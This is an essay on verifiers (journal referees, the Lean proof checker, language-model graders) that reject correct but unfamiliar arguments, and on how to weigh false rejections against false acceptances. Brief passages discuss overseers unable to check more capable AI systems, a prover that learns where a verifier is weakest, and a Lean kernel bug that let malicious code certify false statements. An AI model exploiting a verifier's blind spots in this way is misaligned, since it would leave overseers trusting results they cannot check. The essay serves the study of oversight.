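# When strict verifiers reject correct but unfamiliar arguments

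## What a strict verifier is, and the two errors it can make

A verifier is a person, program or model that decides whether to accept someone else's argument or answer. Examples include journal referees, examiners, proof-checking software and language models that grade other language models. A verifier can err by accepting an incorrect argument or by rejecting a correct one. Wrong rejections become more likely when the verifier insists on familiar forms of justification and has never learned to check the form the argument takes.

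In 1888 the mathematician David Hilbert proved a theorem about invariants, which are expressions in a polynomial's coefficients that keep their value under certain linear changes of the variables. (For example, the discriminant b² − 4ac is an invariant of ax² + bxy + cy².) The theorem states that a finite list of invariants is enough to generate all the others. Paul Gordan, the leading expert on the subject, had constructed such lists for polynomials in two variables and had tried for some twenty years to do the same for more variables. Hilbert showed that a finite list must exist without giving a way to find it.

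MacTutor's *Paul Albert Gordan* recounts that Gordan refereed the paper for the journal *Mathematische Annalen*. He complained to Felix Klein, who had to decide what to print, that Hilbert "thinks it suffices that no one contradict his proof". Hilbert replied that he would change nothing until someone raised a "definite and irrefutable objection", and Klein printed the paper unchanged.

According to Inventaire's *Paul Gordan*, Gordan encouraged Hilbert, used his results, and correctly pointed out in his report that some of the reasoning was incomplete. Popular versions of the story unfairly make him an enemy of the new method. The famous remark that the proof was theology and not mathematics first appears 25 years after the event. A referee can evidently be right about gaps in a paper whose theorem and method are both sound.

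### The two errors

A verifier makes a false rejection when it rejects a correct argument and a false acceptance when it accepts an incorrect one. How often it makes each error depends partly on its strictness, which is how much evidence of correctness it demands before accepting an argument. It also depends partly on its sensitivity, which is how well it tells correct arguments from incorrect ones at any level of strictness. If a referee becomes stricter but no more sensitive, they will accept fewer incorrect papers but also reject more correct ones.

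Suppose that 100 arguments arrive and 60 of them are correct. A strict verifier refuses 30% of correct arguments and accepts 5% of incorrect ones. (These figures are invented.)

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument is correct | 42 | 18 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Argument is incorrect | 2 (false acceptances) | 38 | 40 |

Of the 44 arguments that this verifier accepts, 42 are correct, so acceptance is strong evidence that an argument is correct. Rejection is weaker evidence that an argument is wrong, since nearly a third of the rejected arguments are correct. These proportions also depend on the base rate, the share of submitted arguments that are correct. If the base rate rose to 90 in 100 and the verifier stayed the same, about three in four rejections would be mistakes. If it fell to 10 in 100, hardly any rejections would be mistakes, but about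 two in five acceptances would be. A level of strictness that suited mostly bad submissions can therefore become wasteful once most submissions are good, depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

Papers on AI graders name these errors in opposite ways. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, calls the rejection of a valid proof a false negative because it counts "valid" as the positive result. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) calls the same error a false positive because it counts a reported flaw as the positive result, and in this case the flaw does not exist. The "false positive" figures in the two papers therefore count opposite errors and should not be compared directly.

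### Why a correct argument fails

Sometimes the form of the argument is the obstacle. A verifier may know every fact that the argument uses but have no practiced way of telling good arguments of that type from bad ones. Gordan, for example, worked by computation towards an explicit result, and Hilbert's proof had no such result to inspect. AI graders show a milder version of this problem. Kong and colleagues examined the valid proofs that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had rejected and found that it often treated an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

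The same model also penalized conventional omissions, the steps that a writer leaves out because a trained reader can supply them. This can happen even when nothing about the argument is new, because the verifier either cannot fill in the missing step or has instructions not to.

Sun describes a different problem, in which a checker rejected a valid proof because it lacked background knowledge. The checker is a language-model agent that splits a proof into steps and tries to write each one out in full, with a source or a proof for every outside theorem. The proof answered Question 7 of FirstProof, a set of research-level problems, and concerned a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group (a type of continuous symmetry group). Specialists in that area assume that such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them faithfully, but the general definition does not require this. The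 checker lacked this background and declined to add linearity as an assumption, so it rejected the proof, which needs that condition. It passed the proof when Sun supplied a reference solution along with the conditions of the problem.

These causes overlap, since a convention is a step that a whole field has agreed to leave out, but they are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. An author can write out a missing step, and an expert can explain a missing convention in a sentence. Neither fix helps much when a verifier has all the steps and facts but does not recognize the type of inference.

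### What a refusal can mean

A verifier who says "this is wrong" is making a claim about the argument and should identify a specific flaw, whereas "this is not yet shown" describes how far the checking has got. Hilbert told Klein that only a charge of error would justify changes, but Gordan, in his report, had come closer to saying that the work was not yet shown.

Sun built this distinction into the checker. Every step starts as OPEN. The checker changes it to VERIFIED once it has written a complete derivation, and to FLAWED only if it can show a definite error, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. It then rechecks the alleged error and returns the step to OPEN if the problem is only convention or wording. A hard step that it cannot complete stays OPEN. But the checker can only accept or reject the proof as a whole. It rejects after five consecutive attempts without progress,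 so a proof with one unfinished step gets the same verdict as a proof with a fatal mistake.

A real error does not always invalidate an argument. The experts who labeled proofs for Kong and colleagues separated fatal errors, which invalidate the whole chain of reasoning, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or an extra line of justification can fix. They read each proof to the end because the first error is often trivial, and a fatal one may come later or not at all.

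Another possible verdict is "this is true but is not a proof". It has become prominent since November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be shareable, be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs do none of this. They don't object to the AI proofs as incomplete, since they readily grant that the proofs mathematicians write are full of gaps and tacit assumptions. According to Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a proof establishes that a theorem is true and also gives an understanding of why. Someone who asks for that understanding can refuse to call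 an argument a proof without misjudging whether it is correct, so the refusal is not a false rejection in the sense of the table. It can have the same effect as one if people take it as a reason not to rely on the theorem.

### Rigor and formal proof

A mathematical argument is a rigorous proof, rather than just a persuasive case, when each step follows from stated assumptions or established results by a type of inference that mathematicians accept. On what philosophers call the Standard View, an ordinary written proof is rigorous because it abbreviates a fully formal one, and someone with enough patience could fill in the rest. *Epistemic Value of Proof* collects the main objections, which are that formal proofs are purely syntactic while informal ones seem to carry knowledge of their subject matter, and that what makes an informal proof succeed does not match what a formal one requires.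 If the Standard View is right, a strict verifier's demand for the missing steps is always fair in principle, even if supplying them is tedious. If the critics are right, an argument may resist expansion into the form the verifier prescribes for reasons unrelated to its soundness.

A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. The most widely used such language is Lean, which has a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. The author writes the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof obeys the rules of the logic. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that the kernel certifies a conditional claim, that the conclusion follows if the assumptions hold. The kernel does not check that the formal statement expresses what the author meant,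 or that the statement is worth proving.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it could pass. Misstatements that can be proved are more dangerous, because Lean will verify a proof that is mathematically meaningless. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration in Lean, found no safeguard against this except human review.

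The kernel can fail too. In July 2026, Lean fixed a bug that had let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones (Lean, 2026). Such false acceptances are rare, and people guard against them by running several independent checkers on the same proof.

The drawback of this reliability is that Lean rejects every argument in ordinary prose, sound or unsound, until someone translates it. The translation can stall when the background mathematics hasn't been formalized. For example, Mathlib lacks some of the definitions behind the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. One recent attempt just to state the conjecture in Lean relied on over 10,000 lines of additional code, according to Xena.

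People can also reject a formal proof wrongly. A critic, Nielsen, read Alpöge's code from the main theorem downward and found that a condition meant to express a geometric property was defined as "True", so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the code contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive from its 175,187 source files and confirmed that the condition is empty and lies on the route to the theorem.

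Nielsen's conclusion does not follow. If a sound kernel accepts a proof of a statement that has no extra hypotheses, the statement is derivable from the axioms, whatever definitions the proof uses. Schiller gives the toy example of a certificate that records the trivial fact "True" and the fact that 5 = 2 + 3. Anyone can read the second fact off the certificate, and the trivial entry does no harm.

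To justify rejecting such a proof, a verifier has to show that the statement is not the intended one, that the code bypassed the kernel (for instance by adding the conclusion as an axiom), or that the kernel or an imported library is faulty. Schiller found that the proof used the standard statement and only the standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted it. Nielsen had tested whether each intermediate notion meant something, which suits human exposition because readers expect it there, but the derivation's validity does not depend on it.

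### Why overseers will meet unfamiliar reasoning

An overseer is a person or model that acts as verifier for an AI system's work, and the system is often more capable than the overseer. Scalable oversight is the study of how to make such judgments reliable as AI systems improve. Some work may be too subtle for overseers to understand, however much time and effort they spend. There may also be so much work that an overseer who could follow any single piece in a month has only ten minutes for it. These two problems are hard to tell apart from the outside, and a strict overseer will refuse to accept the work in either case.

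Unfamiliar arguments are likely to be common. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh expects mechanical reasoning to change both what mathematics is and how people do it, and considers how machines might alter its conceptual language. AI systems learn from human texts, so they tend to argue as people do, but training that rewards correct answers does not require them to reason in familiar ways. Alpöge's proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper, and he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Lean's kernel could at least check that proof. An overseer who reviews an experimental design or a medical recommendation has no such program, and must decide how far to trust a type of reasoning that nobody has taught them to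 check.

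## How to weigh wrongly rejecting against wrongly accepting

A verifier that cannot avoid both errors has to decide how much of each to risk. Suppose it has examined an argument and puts the probability that the argument is correct at p. Let L_FA be the loss from a false acceptance and L_FR the loss from a false rejection, and let right decisions cost nothing. Accepting then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_FA, and rejecting has an expected loss of p × L_FR. Accepting is the better choice when (1 − p) × L_FA is less than p × L_FR, which rearranges to:

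p > L_FA / (L_FA + L_FR)

If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and the verifier should accept an argument only when it is more than 90% sure that it is correct. If the two errors do equal harm, the threshold is 0.5, and the verifier should accept any argument that is more likely right than wrong.

The threshold can also be very low. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, finds such a case in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry even though it may lead nowhere. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort wasted on a failed search, searching is rational when the chance of success is about one in a thousand.

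### Who decides what an error costs

Philosophers of science call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term from Carl Hempel. Rudner (1953) gave the best-known argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, showing that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should require more evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

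Jeffrey objected that the harm done by an error about a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is used. The same evidence that a vaccine contains no active polio virus might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. A scientific law has so many possible uses that no single figure could measure the harm of wrongly accepting it. Jeffrey therefore wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

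Rudner had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability p has accepted a hypothesis about the probability. That is true, but a reported probability, unlike a bare verdict, still lets each user apply a threshold that fits their own losses.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas gives two reasons why scientists cannot leave the whole problem to the users. People treat what scientists affirm as authoritative and act on it. Scientists also risk error long before they announce a conclusion, when they choose a method or decide which data to count as sound, and the public never sees those choices. Douglas's main example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, where the choice of significance level shifts the balance between false alarms and missed effects.

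Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reply that a significance level is only used to decide whether a set of data shows an effect. They argue that scientists accept a theory after several kinds of evidence have ruled out the alternatives, and that bringing in social values would tend to end debates too early.

Jeffrey's proposal is attractive for verifiers of arguments because the same theorem may be used as a step toward a conjecture or as the basis of a security system. But it needs a verifier who can estimate the probability that an argument is correct. Someone who has never learned to check a type of argument has little basis for that estimate, and a low figure may reflect their inexperience more than any weakness in the argument. Many verifiers also have no way to report a probability, because a journal either publishes a paper or rejects it.

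### How the base rate enters

The value of p depends on the base rate as well as on what the verifier finds. Suppose 1,000 arguments arrive, 10% of them are correct, and the verifier rejects 20% of correct arguments and accepts 5% of incorrect ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument is correct | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Argument is incorrect | 45 | 855 | 900 |

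An argument that passes has a 64% chance of being correct (80 out of 125). That is high enough to accept it if the two errors are equally harmful, but far below the 90% required if a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection. In that case, the 45 false acceptances and 20 false rejections do 45 × 9 + 20 = 425 units of harm, while rejecting all 1,000 arguments unread would do only 100. Even with a false acceptance rate of 5%, using this verifier is therefore worse than rejecting everything.

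The same verifier's acceptances are much more reliable when more of the submissions are correct. Once 36% of submissions are correct, an accepted argument has a 90% chance of being correct. If 90% are correct, most of the rejected arguments are correct too, and someone for whom wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting are equally harmful should rely on them despite the rejection.

Even a verifier that never rejects a correct argument can accept mostly wrong ones when correct arguments are rare. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason mathematically, considers a verifier that accepts every correct answer and a fraction ε of incorrect ones. If a model answers correctly with probability α, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε). If ε is 5%, that share is 31% when the model is right one time in ten and 83% when it is right one time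 in a hundred.

A verifier can reasonably treat unfamiliarity as evidence against an argument if most of the unfamiliar arguments it has checked were wrong. This inference fails when the source of the arguments changes, for instance when unfamiliar arguments start to come from a prover that is usually right.

### Strictness and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives exact measures of strictness and sensitivity. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) describes an observer who gets some amount of evidence from each case. Cases with and without a signal produce overlapping ranges of evidence, and the observer sets a cutoff, called the criterion. For a verifier, the evidence is how correct an argument looks, and the criterion is the verifier's strictness.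 Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for correct arguments and the average for incorrect ones, usually measured in standard deviations.

Lynn and colleagues find the best criterion by weighting the payoff of each of the four possible outcomes by how often it occurs. When right decisions cost nothing, their method comes to this: accept if the evidence is at least R times as likely to come from a correct argument as from an incorrect one, where

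R = (incorrect submissions / correct submissions) × (L_FA / L_FR)

This is the threshold rule in terms of odds. It shows that a low base rate and serious harm from false acceptance justify strictness in exactly the same way.

The table below keeps sensitivity fixed and changes only the criterion. It assumes that both ranges of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, with centers about 2.5 standard deviations apart, which reproduces the verifier with 20% and 5% error rates. The losses are for 1,000 arguments, 100 of them correct, with a false acceptance weighted nine times as heavily as a false rejection.

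| Correct arguments rejected | Incorrect arguments accepted | Correct ones that pass | Incorrect ones that pass | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 95 | 180 | 1,625 |
| 20% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 425 |
| 44% | 1% | 56 | 9 | 125 |
| 70% | 0.13% | 30 | 1 | about 80 |

The last row shows the best criterion for this verifier, which rejects 70% of correct arguments. A high rate of false rejection therefore doesn't prove that a verifier's criterion is badly set. But the best criterion is much less strict when more of the submissions are correct. If 90% of them were correct and the losses stayed the same, R would fall from 81 to 1, and the best criterion would reject only 11% of correct arguments.

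As Douglas points out, reducing both errors at once requires a more accurate test. If better checking moved the two averages 3.3 standard deviations apart, the verifier could keep both error rates at 5%.

We need both error rates to tell whether a verifier has become stricter or merely worse. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point in *Beyond detection rate* about people who watch for rare events and detect fewer of them over time. These people will raise more false alarms if their sensitivity has dropped, and fewer if they have become more cautious. The two explanations are hard to separate when false alarms are close to zero from the start.

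Kong and colleagues report an unusually clear case in which only a verifier's strictness changed. They trained a language model to check proofs and tested it on 94 proofs held out from training. At one stage they added difficult training examples, most of them invalid proofs. The model's acceptance of valid proofs fell from 66.1% to 56.8%, and its rejection of invalid ones rose from 72.1% to 79.8%. On the bell-curve assumption, its sensitivity was 1.0 standard deviations both before and after, so the added examples made it reject more proofs without making it better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

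Kong and colleagues then added about 1,200 correct proofs, made by repairing flawed ones. The share of valid proofs the model accepted rose to 81.4%. It rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs, and its sensitivity was about 1.6. The model had been rejecting valid proofs partly because its training data contained too few of them.

### Completeness and soundness

In computer science, interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, let a verifier reduce false acceptances almost to nothing with little downside. A powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. The completeness error, the counterpart of false rejection, is the probability that the verifier rejects a true statement when the prover follows the protocol. The soundness error, the counterpart of false acceptance, is the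 highest probability with which any prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false statement accepted.

A related result, the PCP theorem, concerns proofs written in a special format that lets a verifier check them by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The *State of the Art Report* (2023) on verified computation explains that one such check can have a soundness error of 1/2, and that σ repetitions reduce it to (1/2)^σ. Twenty repetitions bring it below one in a million. In the standard version, a correct proof in the right format always passes, so the repetitions cause no false rejections.

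Repetition works this well because the verifier makes new random choices each time, so a false proof that passed one check is no more likely to pass the next. But a person or a language model that rereads an argument brings the same knowledge and blind spots to every reading.

Completeness in the technical sense guarantees acceptance only to a prover who follows the protocol. A sound argument in any other form may be rejected, as Lean rejects ordinary prose. A verifier can therefore be complete and still reject every correct argument of an unfamiliar kind.

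### Unanimous checking

The nearest equivalent for AI graders is to check a proof several times and accept it only if it passes every check. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*.

Suppose one pass rejects a correct argument with probability a and accepts an incorrect one with probability b. If k passes err independently, all k accept a correct argument with probability (1 − a)ᵏ and an incorrect one with probability bᵏ. *Odds Law* (2026) states the equivalent result that each acceptance multiplies the odds that the argument is correct by (1 − a)/b.

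If a verifier rejects 20% of correct arguments and accepts 5% of incorrect ones, each acceptance multiplies the odds that an argument is correct by 0.8/0.05 = 16. If one submission in ten is correct, the odds start at 1 to 9. One acceptance raises the probability of correctness to 64%, two raise it to 97%, and three raise it to more than 99%. But only 80 of every 100 correct arguments pass one check, 64 pass two, and 51 pass all three.

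Kong and colleagues ran their trained checker eight times on each of the 94 proofs and accepted a proof only if all eight runs accepted it.

| | One pass | Eight passes, if errors were independent | Eight passes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | nearly 100% | 85.0% |

The measured figures are far from the prediction, so the passes must share most of their errors. The unanimity rule rejected far fewer valid proofs than it would have if the errors were independent, and it also caught far fewer invalid ones. The test set is so small that the drop of two percentage points in accepted valid proofs amounts to fewer than two proofs, and the true drop could be somewhat larger or close to zero.

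*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes shared errors by giving each answer its own probability q of being accepted on any one pass. Repeated passes can change the verdict on an answer only if its q is strictly between 0 and 1. The results of Kong and colleagues would make sense if the checker gave most valid proofs the same verdict every time but gave some invalid ones different verdicts on different passes, so that an extra pass occasionally found a flaw that the others had missed.

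Iyengar also shows that many judges can make the same mistake. Eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random, raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% with a single verdict to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter.

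Huang and colleagues explain why requiring unanimity can help where voting does not. Most passes miss a subtle flaw, so a majority vote accepts the proof, but under unanimity one pass that finds the flaw is enough to reject it. They add that current models usually reason soundly before they point to an error, so a lone objection is seldom baseless. In their test on 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, GPT-5-mini checked each whole proof and then progressively smaller parts, up to seven checks in all. The share of flawed proofs it caught rose from about 66% to 82%, and the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 91.7% to 85.0%.

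Some of that fall may not be real. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the rejections that counted as errors because human graders had given the proof full marks. In nine of 20 such rejections, GPT-5 had found a critical mistake that the graders had overlooked. In another nine it had objected to something minor, and the remaining two made no sense. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 made no sense. A strong verifier's measured rate of false rejection can therefore be too high because graders gave flawed proofs full marks, while a weak verifier's rate mostly reflects its own mistakes.

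An unfamiliar argument can fare worse under unanimity than these averages suggest. Suppose a valid proof contains an unusual step that gives each pass a one-in-eight chance of rejecting the proof. A single pass would accept it 87.5% of the time, but eight passes would all accept it only about 34% of the time ((7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.34). If every pass rejects the proof because of that step, unanimity makes no difference, since a single pass would reject it too. Unanimity therefore harms valid arguments that the verifier rejects only some of the time, because one rejection is enough to fail them even when most passes accept.

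### A prover that keeps trying

The best argument for strictness is that a prover may get many attempts. If each of n wrong arguments independently has probability b of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. With b at 5%, that probability is 64% for twenty attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. To keep it at 5% over twenty attempts, the verifier would have to lower b to about 0.26%. At the sensitivity assumed in the table of criteria, it would then reject 62% of correct arguments.

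The formula assumes that every attempt is wrong. An honest prover also produces correct arguments, and these compete to be accepted. Iyengar works out this case for a system that draws N candidate answers and submits one at random from those that the verifier accepts. If s is the probability that a candidate passes, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

(share of accepted candidates that are correct) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

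More attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept an answer, but they cannot raise the chance of success above the share of accepted answers that are correct. If 10% of candidate answers are correct, and the verifier wrongly rejects 20% of the correct ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the incorrect ones, twenty attempts end in a correct answer about 60% of the time, a wrong one 33% of the time and no accepted answer 7% of the time.

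In practice, wrong answers become more of a problem as attempts accumulate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied programs written by language models and checked by unit tests, which are small automatic checks. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When the researchers penalized programs that passed the tests but had hidden bugs, further attempts soon helped less and less, and eventually did harm.

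A prover that learns what the verifier accepts is even more dangerous, because its attempts are no longer random draws and it can look for arguments on which the verifier is weakest. The average false acceptance rate is a poor guide to how often the verifier accepts those arguments. Soundness error therefore covers the worst possible prover. Even without deliberate search, wrong answers from better models can be harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 older models on a set of programming tasks whose original tests were incomplete. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, the strongest in the group.

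A verifier that gives scores is easier to adjust than one that only passes or fails, because an overseer can move its cutoff. Iyengar had 19 scoring models rate answers from a larger and a smaller version of Llama 3.1. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of the 19 passed more wrong answers from the larger version. When Iyengar reset the cutoff for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. Strictness should therefore depend on which AI system is submitting answers, and an overseer needs to measure the verifier's error rates again whenever that system changes.

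False acceptances can also build on one another. *NOVA* (2026) analyzes systems that collect the results a verifier accepts and use them to generate more. If the false acceptance rate stays fixed, invalid results can enter the collection faster than new genuine ones. The system then imitates the invalid results and produces more of them. For the same reason, a lax verifier is a bad source of rewards in training.

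### When a rejection is cheap

This argument for strictness assumes that a false rejection does little harm, but the harm depends on what happens to the rejected argument. L_FR is only the loss from delay if someone keeps the argument and can resubmit it, but it is the argument's full value if the argument is thrown away. Suppose that a false acceptance loses nine units of value. The threshold is then 0.9 if a false rejection only causes a delay that loses one unit, but 0.5 if it loses nine.

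Iyengar's results for AI agents that fix bugs in real software show the difference. When an agent had only one attempt at each bug, submitting its fix without any check solved 32.5% of the bugs. Discarding every fix that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier threw out some correct fixes and the agent had nothing to put in their place. With two attempts a lenient cutoff was best, and a stricter one paid off from four attempts onward. (These figures count only how many bugs the agent solved. If a bad fix does more harm than no fix, checking can be worthwhile even with one attempt.)

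Resubmission helps most when the verifier's errors are random. A verifier that wrongly rejects 20% of correct arguments, independently each time, would reject the same correct argument twice only 4% of the time. But a verifier that rejects an argument because it cannot follow that type of reasoning will probably reject it again. The second attempt has to change something, such as by answering a specific objection, translating the argument into a form the verifier can check, or using a different verifier.

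Unrestricted resubmission would also help wrong arguments. If a verifier has probability b of accepting a wrong argument on each independent attempt, the chance that it accepts the argument at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ, which rises with each resubmission. The verifier can limit this by asking the author to address its objection before it looks again, but this works only if the rejection included an objection precise enough to answer, as Hilbert demanded of Gordan.

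When a rejected argument is new, more attempts by the prover are a poor substitute for reviewing it again. An agent whose correct bug fix is rejected can write an equivalent one, but a prover whose original proof is rejected may not find the idea again in the next twenty attempts. If the verifier rejects that type of reasoning every time, only conventional proofs will get through.

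## How mathematicians used methods they could not yet justify

A verifier's refusal does less harm if people can keep using the result while they look for a better argument. Mathematicians have often done this. Provisional acceptance means using a method or result under stated limits before its justification meets the accepted standard, and the limits vary.

### Ways of working without a proof

One safeguard is to check a doubtful method against an independent one. In the 1890s the English engineer Oliver Heaviside solved differential equations by writing p for the operation d/dt and treating p as a number in ordinary algebra. He applied this to a long telegraph cable with resistance R and capacitance C per unit length. When a constant voltage E is switched on, his method gave the current entering the cable as E√(C/R) times "√p applied to 1", where 1 stands for a constant switched on at time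 zero. Half a differentiation, √p, had no agreed meaning. But Fourier's methods had already given the current as E√(C/(πRt)), so Heaviside concluded that √p applied to 1 equals 1/√(πt), and he used this rule in other problems.

The two methods shared few steps, so their agreement was much better evidence than a second reading of the same algebra. Engineers could also compare a predicted current with a measured one, which tested the answer but not the reasoning. The rule became risky when Heaviside applied it to problems that had no second method of solution.

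Archimedes used a doubtful method only to find results, and then proved them in another way. In the *Method*, a letter to Eratosthenes, he imagined a segment of a parabola as made up of thin lines and balanced them on a lever against the lines of a triangle. This gave the segment four-thirds the area of the triangle with the same base and height. He told Eratosthenes that the balancing was not a proof, but that a proof is easier to find once you know the answer. His proof showed that any larger or smaller area leads to a contradiction. Even a very strict verifier could accept this proof, because it doesn't depend on the balancing argument. But readers of such a proof may never learn how the result was found. The *Method* was lost until 1906, so for centuries mathematicians had Archimedes' proofs without knowing how he had found the results.

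Leonhard Euler used a doubtful method to give sums to divergent series, but only when a series came from expanding a definite formula. He took the formula's value as the sum. For example, the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … diverges because its running totals alternate between 1 and 0. Setting x = 1 in 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − x³ + … produces this series and gives it the sum 1/2. Jean-Charles Callet later pointed out that (1 + x)/(1 + x + x²) = 1 − x² + x³ − x⁵ + …, which at x = 1 seems to give the same series with the sum 2/3. Joseph-Louis Lagrange answered that the missing powers of x count as zeros, so Callet's series is 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + …. Euler's restriction was sensible, but he had not stated it precisely enough to settle such cases.

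Number theorists have long labeled some theorems "assuming the Riemann hypothesis". Lowell Schoenfeld, for example, proved in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, by less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. A referee could accept this as an ordinary proof, because it establishes only that the bound follows from the hypothesis. The November 2026 proof of the hypothesis removes the condition without requiring anyone to redo Schoenfeld's work. Theorems that assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions, remain conditional until that stronger statement is proved.

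Labeling unproved assumptions matters more when a result depends on many of them. *Theoretical mathematics* (Jaffe and Quinn, 1993) describes "pyramids of conjectures" in number theory and algebraic geometry. If a theorem depends on five conjectures, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77% (0.95⁵). A reader can work this out only if every paper the theorem builds on has kept its conjectures labeled.

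In 1889 the Italian geometer Guido Castelnuovo solved a counting problem about algebraic curves by letting a curve split into simpler pieces and assuming the count stayed the same. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022), in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, quote his admission that this principle rested more on intuition and "various verifications" than on real mathematical reasoning. He thought using it would still benefit science if the author said clearly what was assumed and what was proved. Felix Klein gave a topological proof in 1892, and Francesco Severi supplied the algebraic part in 1921, under mild assumptions.

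### Keeping speculation and proof apart

Jaffe and Quinn wanted to extend this kind of labeling to all unproved work. At the time, physicists such as Edward Witten were using quantum field theory and string theory to make striking mathematical claims without proving them. Jaffe and Quinn called such work "theoretical mathematics", by analogy with theoretical physics. They compared proof to experiment because both make claims reliable and often turn up unexpected facts.

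"Theoretical Mathematics", a 1993 paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, proposed that speculative papers use "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". A word such as "speculative" in a paper's title would warn anyone who saw it cited. Jaffe and Quinn also wanted to reserve a major share of the credit for whoever eventually gave a rigorous proof.

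The rule about credit was meant to prevent what they called dead areas. If someone has already claimed a theorem, another mathematician gets little reward for "filling in the details", even if this is most of the work. Claims without proofs can also hold up competing work. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory. Two years later no proof had appeared, so James Glimm, Jaffe and Thomas Spencer resumed their own work on the problem and eventually gave two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

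Jaffe and Quinn also write that when mathematicians cannot tell speculation from proof in what they read, they fall back on rules of thumb, such as treating anything that uses functional integrals (integrals over a space of functions) as speculative. Some uses of functional integrals are fully rigorous, and the rule causes difficulties for the mathematicians who rely on them. Readers who follow the rule can reject a correct argument because of its type. Reliable labels would reduce these false rejections because readers would depend less on such rules.

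Respondents to Jaffe and Quinn agreed that authors should be honest about what they had proved, but disagreed about much else. Atiyah (1994), in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, complained that Jaffe and Quinn presented a "sanitized view" of the subject. He argued that new ideas are often dubious in their early stages, and that mathematics would have been poorer if earlier generations had refused Euler's divergent series. He also noted that mathematicians had since rigorously proved many results from physics by other methods, which gave them more confidence in the physical arguments behind those results. This track record is reasonable evidence, but the results that mathematicians prove first may be the easier ones, and the rest may be less reliable.

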